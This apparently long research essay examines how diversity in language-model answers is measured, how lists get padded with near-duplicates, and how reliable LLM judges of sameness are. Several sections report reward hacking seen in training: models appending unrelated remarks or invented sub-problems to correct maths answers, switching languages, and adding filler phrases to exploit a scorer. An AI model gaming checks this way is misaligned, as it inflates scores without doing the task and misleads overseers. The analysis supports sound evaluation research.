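*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures, including the Vendi score, on sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. None of the measures responded to only one of the three, so it can be hard to tell why a score has changed. A request for five different answers is mainly about the number of categories. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, and the best measure's was 0.88. Both did better than the average distance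 between pairs, a popular measure, but some results changed with the embedding model.

The Vendi score can fall when answers become more different. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three points on a circle, use the cosine as the similarity, and move one point further from the other two. The score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The formula for two answers helps to explain this, because it gives the same result for similarities of s and −s. Two points directly opposite each other on the circle have a cosine of −1 and score 1, the same as two identical points.

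Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a measure of diversity. It should rise when any distance between items grows, fall when a duplicate replaces a non-duplicate, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that another measure meets all three for points in Euclidean space. Meeting these requirements removes some odd behaviour, but it doesn't determine what score amounts to five different answers.

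Counting classes does give a definite answer, but that answer depends on how similar two answers must be to count as the same. *When Models Disagree* (2026) grouped labels that four language models had produced for an analysis of public comments. As the maximum distance within a group rose from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5, the number of groups fell from 66 to 52 to 36. The models ranked in the same order at all three thresholds, with Llama having the largest share of second-round labels that matched no group from the first round, followed by Mistral, GPT and Gemini. An arbitrary threshold may therefore be good enough for comparing how varied different models' answers are, but not for deciding whether a model gave five different answers.

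Where the line falls between "same" and "different" also matters more for some kinds of answer than for others. Two plans for a holiday in Paris can be alike to many degrees, while short answers such as "Paris" and "Madrid" leave little room for partial likeness. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which LLM judges grouped short factual answers with about 94 per cent accuracy, and most of the errors involved wordy refusals to answer.

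## How does an unstated relation let a system pad its list?

People who ask for ten different answers rarely set a threshold of likeness, or even say what kind of likeness matters. Suppose someone asks for ten different ways to cut the heating bill of an old house, and a model suggests these:

1. Seal the gaps around the doors.
2. Seal the gaps around the windows.
3. Fit a draught brush to the letterbox.
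4. Insulate the loft.
5. Add a second layer of loft insulation.
6. Insulate the loft hatch.
7. Turn the thermostat down by one degree.
8. Turn the thermostat down by two degrees.
9. Turn the thermostat down at night.
10. Turn the thermostat down when nobody is home.

The householder might count three ways here: stop draughts, insulate the loft and heat the house less. But any two separate answers differ in some respect, if only in their wording, and the request doesn't exclude any kind of difference. The system can therefore easily defend the list by using the finest relation, under which each answer is equivalent only to itself. A grader with no further instructions can reject exact copies but has no clear reason to reject anything else.

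If the checked relation is finer than the intended one, answers that the check counts as different can belong to the same intended class. So n answers that all pass the check may fall into anywhere from 1 to n intended classes. If they fall into m classes, n − m of the answers are padding, which is 10 − 3 = 7 for the heating list. Adding one carbon atom to a known molecule, as AddCarbon does, exploits the same gap, and so does adding a detour to a proof.

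### Where a variant becomes cheaper than an idea

Padding pays when new ideas get harder to find and variants don't. Suppose the first idea costs 1 unit of effort, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, while a variant of an idea already on the list always costs 3.5. A list of ten with m ideas and 10 − m variants then costs

$$C(m) = \frac{m(m+1)}{2} + 3.5\,(10 - m)$$

| Ideas | Variants | Total cost |
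|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 31 |
| 3 | 7 | 30.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 31 |
| 5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 38.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 55 |

The list that takes the least effort has three ideas and seven variants, like the one about heating. Each of the first three ideas takes less effort than a variant, but the fourth takes 4 units, more than a variant, so padding takes less effort from the fourth answer on.

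Asking for more answers doesn't produce more ideas in this model. The lowest-effort list of twenty still has three ideas, now with 17 variants. The number of ideas depends on how much effort each variant takes. If a variant takes 0.5 units of effort, the lowest-effort list of ten has one idea and nine variants, and takes 5.5 units in total. If a variant takes 7.5 units, for example because the checker rejects most variants and the system has to try several, the lowest-effort list of ten has seven ideas. If the checker accepts no variants, the system has to find ten ideas, which takes 55 units, or return a short list.

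The numbers are invented, but it is realistic for new ideas to become harder to find. If a model chooses at random among twelve equally likely ideas, it finds the first new one in one attempt, but after the ninth it needs four more attempts on average to find the tenth, and after the eleventh it needs twelve more to find the last. In Si and colleagues' experiment with research proposals, the share of new ideas fell with each batch. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, note a similar imbalance in training, that a model seldom gets the reward for correctly answering a hard problem, while a reward for being different is much easier to get.

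A system with too few ideas to fill a fixed quota will pad its list, even if it doesn't intend to deceive or compare the effort that different answers take. If it has only four ideas and must give ten answers, at least six of them must repeat an idea. Suppose a model draws ten answers at random from four equally likely ideas and words each answer differently. The expected number of distinct ideas is 4 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or about 3.8, but exact match counts all ten answers as different.

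### Fewer ideas with the same score for wording

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured both counts before and after reinforcement learning, which shows how far apart the two can get. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a second model scored their quality. They then tested the trained model on *NoveltyBench*, which counts distinct answers out of ten.

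They also tried two rewards that multiply quality by a measure of difference. One measure is the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer to the prompt. The other, used in their own method, DARLING, comes from a classifier that sorts the answers into classes.

| Reward in training | Distinct answers in ten | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.28 | 93.9% |
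| Quality | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Quality × new word sequences | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × difference in class (DARLING) | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Training on quality alone removed about 60 per cent of the distinct answers, while the score for wording fell by only 1.1 percentage points. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the distinct count fell from 2.95 to 2.31 but the score for wording rose from 91.7 to 94.6 per cent, so anyone who checked only the wording would have reported an improvement.

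The reward for new word sequences recovered less than half of the lost answers because it can score three wordings of one idea higher than three different ideas. The three paraphrases of the backup advice from earlier share no four-word sequence, so each gets the full score of 1. The three sentences with different advice all begin "Every week you should", so they score only 0.75 or 0.8.

DARLING instead scores an answer by the share of the other answers that belong to different classes. In an example from the paper, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. If a "bug" joke has a quality of 0.9 and a joke with a new idea has a quality of 0.7, multiplying quality by this score gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.7, so the weaker joke gets the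 higher reward.

The difference between the two rewards didn't show up in quality scores either. When GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, it preferred the model trained with the word-sequence reward 66.5 per cent of the time and the one trained with DARLING 65.3 per cent.

DARLING's lead might be smaller for a user than it looks, for two reasons. Its classifier learned from the same human-labelled pairs as the classifier that counts distinct answers in *NoveltyBench*, so the test applies a relation very close to the one that training rewarded. DARLING's classifier agreed with people on only 78 per cent of test pairs, and the model may have learned to exploit some mistakes that the two classifiers share. Li and colleagues also changed the training formula so that it no longer divided each reward by the standard deviation of its group. With the usual division,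 the distinct count was 2.79 for the word-sequence reward and 3.35 for the classifier, so the choice of relation and the change of formula both contributed to the result.

### Text after the answer

In mathematics, the word-sequence reward led to a cruder kind of padding. A program checked the final answer, and only correct solutions could receive any reward. The model, Qwen3-4B, often gained extra reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. In one case, it gave its final answer, 8, then discussed which parts had been tough, what it had learned, what similar problems might look like and how hard it would rate this one. These remarks added new word sequences without affecting the program's check of the answer.

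Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a training reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Training with the word-sequence reward didn't help with the mathematics. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, a single attempt was right 22.5 per cent of the time after that training, compared with 23.4 per cent after training on correctness alone and 26.9 per cent after training with DARLING.

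The problem remains when a system compares meaning instead of wording. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use embeddings to measure how different a group of answers is, and add that score to the reward for quality. When they tried this on school maths problems with a reward that checked only the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant material. Asked how many gold and silver coins a girl has, it gave the correct total, 110, and then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. An embedding covers the whole text, so the unrelated question makes the answer score as more different from the others.

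The researchers then multiplied the diversity score by the similarity between the prompt and the answer, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model got around this too. After correctly working out that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours, it made up and solved a second problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog. This problem looks relevant because it is also about Bobby, but it wasn't part of the question.

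Replacing the answer check with a model that scores the quality of the whole response did work. Chen and colleagues report no reward hacking of this kind with such a model, but they list the need for one as a limitation, because training for reasoning often checks only the final answer.

### Two cities or eleven

Even without irrelevant text, a measure of difference can give a high score to a group of answers that contains few ideas. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a group by its embeddings. One is the average distance between pairs of answers. The other is the *determinant* of the table of similarities, which is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones.

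Suppose a model gives four answers that consist of two unrelated ideas, each stated twice. Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, so the average distance is 0.67. If the model instead gives four different ideas, with a similarity of 0.35 between every pair, the average distance is 0.65. Repeating two ideas therefore gets a slightly higher average distance than giving four. The determinant of the similarity matrix reverses this ranking, with 0 for the first list and 0.56 for the second.

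The researchers tested both measures by training a model to recommend a city to visit and sampling 100 recommendations each time.

| Training | Recommendations in 100 |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| With average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| With determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

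With average distance, two cities account for 85 of the 100 recommendations, as expected from the example with four answers. The determinant produced eleven cities instead of four, but just three of them account for 86 recommendations, so the practical gain is smaller than one would expect from the number of cities. The effective number of cities, calculated from the entropy as in the section on degrees of likeness, is 1.1 for the first row, 3.0 for the second and 4.6 for the third.

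The determinant has its own weakness. The training formula uses its logarithm, which goes to minus infinity as two answers become identical, so avoiding a single repeat could outweigh any amount of quality. Chen and colleagues therefore add a constant γ, normally 1, to each entry on the diagonal of the similarity table. For two answers, the determinant becomes

$$(1 + \gamma)^2 - s^2$$

If two identical answers become completely unrelated, the logarithm rises by 0.29 when γ is 1 and by 1.75 when γ is 0.1. The smaller constant therefore gives difference about six times as much weight relative to quality. In a test on general instructions, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. Lowering it only to 0.5 raised the share to 0.83 without reducing quality.

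### Gates and penalties

A common defence is a *quality gate*, which gives credit for difference only to answers that are good enough. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines one with several penalties in a training method called MoDA. The model writes six answers to each prompt, each under a different instruction such as "You are role 1". The reward for an answer is

$$r = \lambda_q\, q + \lambda_d\, g\, d - \text{penalties}$$

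where q is a reward for quality and d is the distance from the answer to its nearest neighbour among the other five. The weights λ set the balance between the two. The gate g is 1 if the answer passes a threshold and 0 if not. The threshold depends on the prompt, because it comes from the scores of five answers that the model gave before training. Using the nearest neighbour also prevents the two-city problem, since an answer with an identical twin has a distance of zero however far away the rest are.

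The penalties are for excessive length, answering in the wrong language, and faulty formatting such as mentioning the role number. Each one discourages a superficial way of making answers look different. Language switching was such a problem with one model, GLM-4-9B, that the researchers raised the weight of that penalty at least a hundredfold.

To see what the gate contributes, they trained versions of Qwen3-8B with other rewards. The table gives accuracy on seven general tests with the role instructions on, and the average distance between answers to open-ended prompts. A distance of 1 means the answers are unrelated on average.

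| Reward | Accuracy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.13 |
| Difference only | 10.7% | 0.99 |
| Quality + difference, equal weights | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Quality + 10 × difference | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Gate and penalties (MoDA) | 71.6% | 0.26 |

Rewarding difference alone produced almost the greatest variety possible but ruined the answers. Simply adding the scores for quality and difference did the same once difference had ten times the weight of quality. MoDA gives difference a hundred times the weight, but behind a gate, and had the highest accuracy in the comparison.

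Work on other tasks uses the same idea. For rewriting training examples, *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) measures variety only among valid rewrites and credits each one for what it adds to the set. For image generators, *GARDO* (2025) lets variety increase the training signal only for images that are better than average, so a strange but poor image gets no increase.

A length penalty was not enough without a gate when Hu and colleagues tested their training method, DIVER, on mathematics. When every answer could earn a bonus for being different, answers became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. A gate that gave the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems.

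That last result seems to conflict with the remarks after the answer in Li and colleagues' experiment, where wrong solutions also earned nothing. The measures of difference were similar, since one of DIVER's two also compares word sequences. But DIVER caps the bonus and reduces its weight during training, which may have left less to gain from extra text. In any case, a gate that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a new solution from an old one with unrelated text added.

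A gate that scores the whole answer is better, but it has the same biases as the model that does the scoring. The gate in *Forty Shades of Blue* gave higher scores to long answers, and GLM-4-9B learned to begin its replies with needless phrases such as "As a model". The model's quality score on *NoveltyBench* fell from 4.14 before MoDA training to 2.74 after it. Removing the phrases raised the score to 3.30, so they explain only about two fifths of the loss.

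The check for valid answers can also be too lenient. In one example, the prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles named six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel by Michael Connelly. The last two seem less likely to appear often in such lists, so some of the six answers may not be valid.

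A system can pad its list even when the checker ignores repeats. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that lists words for the emotions a person shows. Its reward treats synonyms as one word, so the model neither gains nor loses by adding "joyful" to "happy", and every extra word is another chance to match the correct list. The model's lists became long and hard to read until the researchers multiplied the reward by a length penalty.

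Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where they trained models to criticise pairs of answers. They could score a critique by *recall*, the share of a human critic's points that it includes, or by *F1*, which also depends on the share of the model's own points that match. They chose F1, partly because recall tends to cause reward hacking. Suppose the human makes four points. A model that makes four points, two of which match, has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.5. If it makes twenty points, three of which match, its recall rises to 0.75, but its F1 falls to 0.25.

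### When the check is too coarse

A checker can prevent padding by using a coarser relation than the person intended, because any ten answers that pass as different will then also differ in the intended sense. But it will also reject answers the person wanted. If it sorts heating advice into draughts, insulation and thermostat settings, it will reject sealing the windows as a repeat of sealing the doors. A householder who has already sealed the doors but still feels a draught from the windows would miss the most useful suggestion.

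In training, a relation that is too coarse can reward mistakes. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem, and the checker counts two attempts as the same if they have the same final answer. Five are right, and the other three give three different wrong answers. By DARLING's formula, each correct attempt differs from three of the other seven and scores 0.43 for difference, while each wrong one differs from all seven and scores 1. The reward for difference would therefore favour errors unless a gate gave wrong attempts no reward. Even with that gate, all the correct attempts get the same score, so a new method earns no more than a familiar one.

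Li and colleagues avoided this by training a separate classifier for mathematics that compares strategies. Its labels came from Llama 3.3 70B, and its 89 per cent agreement on test pairs was with that model's labels rather than with people's. The labelling instructions count two solutions as different if they differ meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps, even when they share a general approach. In *Rewarding the Rare*, the judge has to ignore differences in sub-steps. Both projects reward models for solving problems in different ways, but a solution that earns extra credit in one could count as a repeat in the other.

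An answer that one person would call padding can be useful to another. In one *NoveltyBench* prompt, a person asks which shop to try first for a leather wallet, and wants one suggestion and no thought process. Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several reasons. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because the reasons differ. They are the same answer for this person, who asked not to hear the reasoning. Someone comparing brands might want both sets of reasons, and a checker that compared only shop names would discard one of them.

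A coarse relation also gives a system an easy excuse to stop. Asked for ten ways to cut a heating bill, it could reply that there is really only one, which is to lose less heat. That reply takes one idea and a sentence of explanation. Asked for five proofs that there are infinitely many primes, it could give Euclid's and add that any other proof establishes the same thing. If the request doesn't state the relation, a system can justify a padded list with a fine relation or a short list with a coarse one.

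Sometimes the claim that no other answer exists is correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives the example of Albert Einstein's birthday, and MoDA allows for such questions by returning to a single ordinary answer when the user leaves out the role instruction. But whether a list is complete depends on the relation, because even a single date can be written in many ways.

A check can be both too fine and too coarse if it separates some answers that should count as the same and groups together others that should count as different. Suppose a teacher wants functions that use different methods, but the grader compares their behaviour on all lists. Of the five functions from the first section, the grader accepts E alongside A, although E uses the same method as A, and rejects C and D, the only ones with new methods. Making the grader stricter or more lenient about behaviour won't correct both mistakes.

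### From training to a single prompt

These experiments show what can happen when training repeatedly rewards a model for passing a particular check. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, each pass through the 10,000 prompts produced 80,000 scored answers, which gave the model many chances to find an easy way to raise its reward. In an ordinary conversation, one request for ten ideas doesn't change the model, and usually no program scores the list, so we can't infer from these results how often models pad lists there.

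The model also wrote each answer without seeing the others, so the fall from 5.28 distinct answers to 2.08 doesn't mean that the trained model could list only two ideas.

The training results suggest why a single list might contain padding. Training on quality concentrates a model's answers on a few common ones. If less common ideas also become harder to produce when the model writes a list, padding starts earlier. But none of these experiments tested that directly, for example by asking the same model for a list of ten before and after training and counting the distinct ideas.

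Jain and colleagues provide the closest evidence from prompts alone. On encyclopaedia questions, Claude 4 Sonnet gave about twice as many distinct answers when the request named what should vary as when it asked only for a "different response", so the model had more perspectives available than it used for the vaguer request. A shortage of ideas can cause padding by itself, but here the vague request seems to have caused much of it.

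Some systems use a score without changing the model. A program that generates a hundred lists and keeps the one with the most varied wording may select a padded list even if most of the hundred aren't padded. An AI agent that can run a duplicate checker on its own list gets feedback within a single task. When the checker rejects an item, the agent can look for a new idea or change the item until it passes, which takes only an added comma if the checker only rejects exact matches.

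## How should the relation be stated and checked?

An added comma gets a repeated answer past a checker only if the checker counts punctuation as a difference. The person asking can rule this out by fixing six things in the request:

- what to compare, such as the final answer, the method or the plot
- what has to vary
- what has to stay the same
- which differences don't count
- how large a difference has to be
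- what to do if fewer than n answers exist

Suppose an editor wants five different stories about a lighthouse keeper. The editor might ask for plots with different endings, all set in the same lighthouse and under a thousand words. The editor could add that new names or weather don't count, that two endings are different enough only if the keeper meets a different fate, and that the model should stop at three stories if it can't think of more. It's easy to forget to say how different the endings must be, but without that rule, drowning at dawn and drowning at dusk could count as different endings.

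The item on what must stay the same determines which answers are valid. The shortage rule determines what counts as complying when no list can contain n distinct answers. The other four items define the equivalence relation.

### Seven plans for a clinic

The manager of a clinic asks, "Give me five different plans to cut our waiting times." Suppose a model has seven candidates:

1. Text every patient a reminder the day before the appointment.
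2. The day before an appointment, send the patient a reminder by text.
3. Phone every patient with a reminder the day before the appointment.
4. Open on Saturday mornings.
5. Stay open late on Wednesdays.
6. Have the clinic's pharmacist deal with repeat prescriptions.
7. Let patients wait at home until they get a text to say the doctor is ready.

To compare behaviour, the manager needs a way to predict what each plan would do. Suppose the clinic has a computer model of its bookings, in which each of the first six plans adds 20 appointments a week. (Reminders do this because people who can't come cancel in time for someone else to take the slot.) Waiting at home adds no appointments but cuts the time people spend in the waiting room. When a doctor is off sick, the clinic drops its extra sessions, so Saturday and late Wednesday opening add no appointments that week.

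Here is the request rewritten under each of the five relations. Every version begins "Give me five plans to cut our waiting times."

| Relation | Rest of the request | Classes | Most plans it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | No two may have the same wording, ignoring capitals and punctuation. | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | 7 |
| Semantic | No two may recommend the same action, however they are worded. | 1, 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | 6 |
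| Behavioural | No two may give the same waits in both of our test weeks, a normal one and one with a doctor off sick. | 1, 2, 3, 6 / 4, 5 / 7 | 3 |
| Structural | Each must cut waits in a different way. A new day, time or message channel doesn't count. | 1, 2, 3 / 4, 5 / 6 / 7 | 4 |
| By purpose | The owners may refuse to pay for longer hours, our phone numbers may be out of date, and the pharmacist may be too busy. None of these problems should rule out two plans. | 1, 2, 3, 7 / 4, 5 / 6 | 3 |

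Plans 1 to 5 satisfy the surface version, although they contain only reminders and longer hours. The semantic version rules out the reworded text reminder, but a list of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 still satisfies it. Under each of the other versions, fewer than five of the seven candidates differ from one another, so the model has to find more or return a shorter list. The behavioural version groups reminders with the pharmacist because they provide the same number of appointments in both weeks. The purpose version groups reminders with waiting at home because both fail if the phone numbers are wrong.

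None of these versions specifies all six things. A fuller one, based on the structural relation, might read: "Give me five plans to cut the number of days patients wait for a routine appointment. Each must work in a different way. Keep our current staff and opening hours. Plans that differ only in wording, day, time or message channel don't count as different. Two plans are different enough if carrying out one would still leave most of the other's benefit to gain. If you can't find five, give me fewer."

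That takes 67 words instead of ten. It rules out Saturdays and late Wednesdays because they change the opening hours, and waiting at home because it doesn't shorten the wait for an appointment. Only reminders and the pharmacist are left, so the model has to find three more plans or return just two.

### Asking for four different proofs

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) tested a request that states most of its relation. They chose math competition problems for which they had found at least three kinds of human solution. They told eleven models to write exactly four solutions to each problem, with "genuinely different core methods or key ideas" and not minor variations of one argument. For comparison, each model also solved every problem four times separately, with no mention of variety.

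An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, summarised every solution and then grouped the summaries by method. Its instructions were more detailed than the request. The judge had to compare the "backbone" of each proof, meaning the main structural move, such as a geometric construction or a reduction to a known theorem. It could also separate two proofs with the same backbone if they relied on different theorems that were essential to reaching the conclusion. Differences in notation, order, level of detail and routine algebra didn't count, and neither did a lemma that only restated the key step. The judge had to merge two proofs unless it could name a different key idea that each depended on.

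The table gives averages per problem for six of the models and for all eleven. In each cell, the first number is for separate attempts and the second is for the single request.

| Model | Distinct methods in four solutions | Correct solutions out of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1.42 → 3.05 | 3.80 → 3.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.58 → 2.31 | 3.51 → 3.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.68 → 2.20 | 2.86 → 3.07 |
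| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.70 → 2.46 | 2.74 → 1.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.26 → 2.32 | 1.30 → 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.97 → 2.66 | 1.55 → 0.65 |
| All eleven models | 1.78 → 2.39 | 2.20 → 1.73 |

Even when explicitly asked for four core methods, the models gave fewer than two and a half per list on average. Some problems may have fewer than four methods, or fewer than four that a model can find, but the models weren't allowed to return fewer solutions.

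The method counts seem to include wrong solutions, since GPT-OSS-120B averaged 2.66 methods but only 0.65 correct solutions. This makes little difference for GPT-5.6-Sol, because an average of only 0.54 of its four solutions were wrong and each wrong solution can add at most one method. An average of at least 2.51 of its methods therefore had a correct solution, compared with at most 1.42 when it made separate attempts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an average of at most 0.65 methods had a correct solution, so most of its apparent variety was useless to anyone who wanted proofs. A separate rating of variety among correct solutions rose for ten of the eleven models, but it leaves out problems where a model got nothing right.

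The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from stating the relation. A model that writes four solutions in one reply has the earlier ones in its context, which would probably help even if the request said only "different". Jain and colleagues' comparison of general and task-specific requests, described earlier, is better evidence of the effect of stating the relation.

### Naming the methods

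A more direct approach is to name the methods you want. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) found that this works well for programs, and that when the prompt doesn't name a method, the model's choice of algorithm can depend on incidental details of the prompt.

Researchers gave models 11 programming tasks, each with several correct algorithms, and added a line of context that didn't specify an algorithm. Some lines were relevant to the choice. In a task to visit every item in a tree-shaped data structure, 89 per cent of solutions were recursive when the prompt stressed readability, and none were when it stressed saving memory. Other lines, such as a team name, a project code or a colour theme, were irrelevant. For the five models that the researchers tested most fully, changing an irrelevant line shifted an algorithm's share of solutions by 26 percentage points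 on average.

Some of that shift is probably chance. The researchers ran each of these prompts only five times per model, so one unusual run changes a share by 20 percentage points, and about a sixth of the prompts produced more than one algorithm when repeated word for word. At least half of the combinations of model, task and type of irrelevant line showed no shift. But in a task on computing Fibonacci numbers, adding an irrelevant line made the solutions more alike. The share that used a particular memory-saving method was 35 per cent without an extra line and between 68 and 84 per cent with one.

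Naming the algorithm was the most reliable remedy the researchers tried. All 120 programs, from runs on three tasks with three models, passed their tests. By a strict comparison of labels, 73 of them (61 per cent) used the named algorithm. After the researchers merged labels that describe the same thing at different levels of detail, 118 did (98 per cent). For example, a program that fills in a table of results from the bottom up is a form of dynamic programming. Measured compliance therefore depended on how large a difference had to be to count.

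Naming a method in the prompt also worked better than hinting at one. When the prompt told GPT-5 to act as a computer science professor, it tried a sophisticated method, matrix exponentiation, in four of five runs, and all five programs failed. When the prompt named matrix exponentiation, GPT-5 used it correctly all five times.

Asking for a method by name works only if the model can carry it out. Petrov and colleagues gave models 445 combinations of a problem and a technique from a human solution. GPT-5.6-Sol solved the problem correctly with the requested technique 91 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 27 per cent. The models' ranking on this test almost matched their ranking for variety when asked for four methods at once (correlation 0.90). The variety of their separate attempts was almost uncorrelated with the variety of the four requested solutions (0.07).

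To name the methods in a request, the person asking has to know them already. A programmer who wants a loop, a sort and a recursive function can name all three. But the clinic's manager wanted to hear of plans that hadn't come to mind, and naming the plans in the request would limit the answers to ones the manager already knew.

### How often judges of sameness are wrong

If the request states a relation but doesn't name the answers, someone has to check which answers count as the same. The 79 per cent accuracy of the *NoveltyBench* classifier, mentioned earlier, comes from the main text of the paper, but an appendix puts it at 71 per cent. The two passages give the same F1 score, 0.811, which helps to show which is right. If the classifier finds M of the matching pairs and makes E errors in total,

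$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{2M + E}$$

With 21 errors and M = 45, this is 90/111, or 0.811. With 29 errors, M = 62 gives 0.810 and M = 63 gives 0.813, so no whole number gives 0.811, and the 71 per cent is probably a mistake. Even 79 per cent may be slightly too high. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs and trained the classifier on 1,000 of them, so they apparently used the remaining 100 both to choose its cut-off and to measure its accuracy.

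An error rate that seems tolerable for pairs can be serious for lists. A checker that rejects any list containing a match must judge all ten pairs correctly to accept five different answers. If it judged each pair correctly 79 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would accept only 9 per cent of such lists. At 95 per cent accuracy, it would accept 60 per cent. It would probably accept a larger share of lists whose answers differ clearly.

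*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) reports a more direct test on lists of five answers. Two experts scored 100 lists by how the answers grouped by meaning, and settled their disagreements by discussion. An LLM judge gave the same score as the experts for 66 per cent of the lists and came within one point for 91 per cent. That may be good enough for averages over many lists, but about a third of the individual scores were wrong.

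The direction in which a judge tends to err also matters. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, asked nine models whether two human-written programs from contest sites behave the same. A pair counts as equivalent if both programs pass all the tests for a problem, and as different if only one does. The table shows how often four of the models were right when the two programs were in different languages. The ranges cover combinations of C++, Java and Python.

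| Judge | Right on equivalent pairs | Right on different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62–64% | 86–92% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 22–48% | 59–81% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 1–2% |

Mistral-7B answered "equivalent" almost every time. On a test with equal numbers of equivalent and different pairs, it would score about 50 per cent, the same as random guessing, but nearly all its errors would be different pairs marked as equivalent. As a checker, it would reject nearly every list of different programs as repetitive. GPT-OSS-20B has the opposite bias and would miss more than a third of the repeats, so a list padded with repeats would often pass. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which way a judge is biased, so anyone choosing a judge should ask for its accuracy on equivalent pairs and on different pairs separately.

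GPT-o4-mini judged equivalence less accurately on harder problems. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it recognised fell from 83 to 54 per cent, and the share of different pairs it wrongly called equivalent rose from 5.5 to 33 per cent.

Sometimes judges disagree only because they use different levels of detail. Narula and colleagues compared algorithm labels from their own program with those from GPT-4o on 110 samples. The labels matched exactly on 80 samples, and on another 17 both were correct but one was more specific. Eight samples were ambiguous, and only five were real disagreements. Specifying the level of detail in the request or the checker's instructions would therefore remove more than half of the mismatches.

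### Does the judge give the same answer twice?

Sun and colleagues had GPT-o4-mini judge 900 pairs three times each, and its verdict changed on 18 per cent of them. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, found similar inconsistency after asking three mathematicians and several language-model set-ups which of two computer-checked proofs takes the less standard route. That question differs slightly from whether two proofs use the same method, but it requires a similar comparison. The best set-up, which used GPT-5 mini, agreed with the majority of the mathematicians on 60 of 76 pairs. When it was run again on the study's 100 questions with the same settings, it changed its decision on 17.

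The mathematicians were unanimous on only 49 of the 76 pairs, so some of the model's apparent errors may be cases where experts could reasonably differ. Somani also checked the raters' consistency by including 12 of the pairs three times each among the 100 questions. The three mathematicians gave the same answer all three times on 9, 11 and 11 of these pairs. A fourth did so on only 4, and had taken about seven seconds on a typical question, so Somani left that rater out. Anyone who relies on a judge, human or not, can check its consistency in the same way by repeating some questions.

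The judge in Petrov and colleagues' study was unstable in another way, because its decision about two proofs could depend on which other proofs it saw. The researchers had it group all the proofs for a problem, then regroup smaller selections of them. It made the same decision both times, together or apart, for 88 to 89 per cent of pairs, although they had instructed it to judge each pair independently of the rest of the batch. When the judge read full proofs instead of summaries, the figure fell to between 79 and 82 per cent. Stability doesn't prove accuracy, since a judge that put everything in one group would be perfectly stable. The researchers inspected the groups and ruled out that problem, but they point out that there is no single correct grouping to compare them with.

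Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict removes some of the inconsistency, but it takes many comparisons. Checking five answers in both orders, three times each, takes 60, and checking ten answers takes 270. Repetition also doesn't correct errors that a judge makes consistently. GPT-o4-mini was wrong at least two times out of three on 81 of the 900 pairs. Sun and colleagues then gave it a longer prompt that defined equivalence as the same output for every possible input, told it to ignore style and structure, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. This corrected nine of the 81. Of the other 72, 17 were faults in the dataset's own labels, so 55 real errors remained despite the explicit definition.

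A second judge helps with some of these. Given the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were both right on 19 of the 81 pairs, but all three models were wrong on 24. For programs, running the code is the better check when possible.

### Differences nobody foresaw

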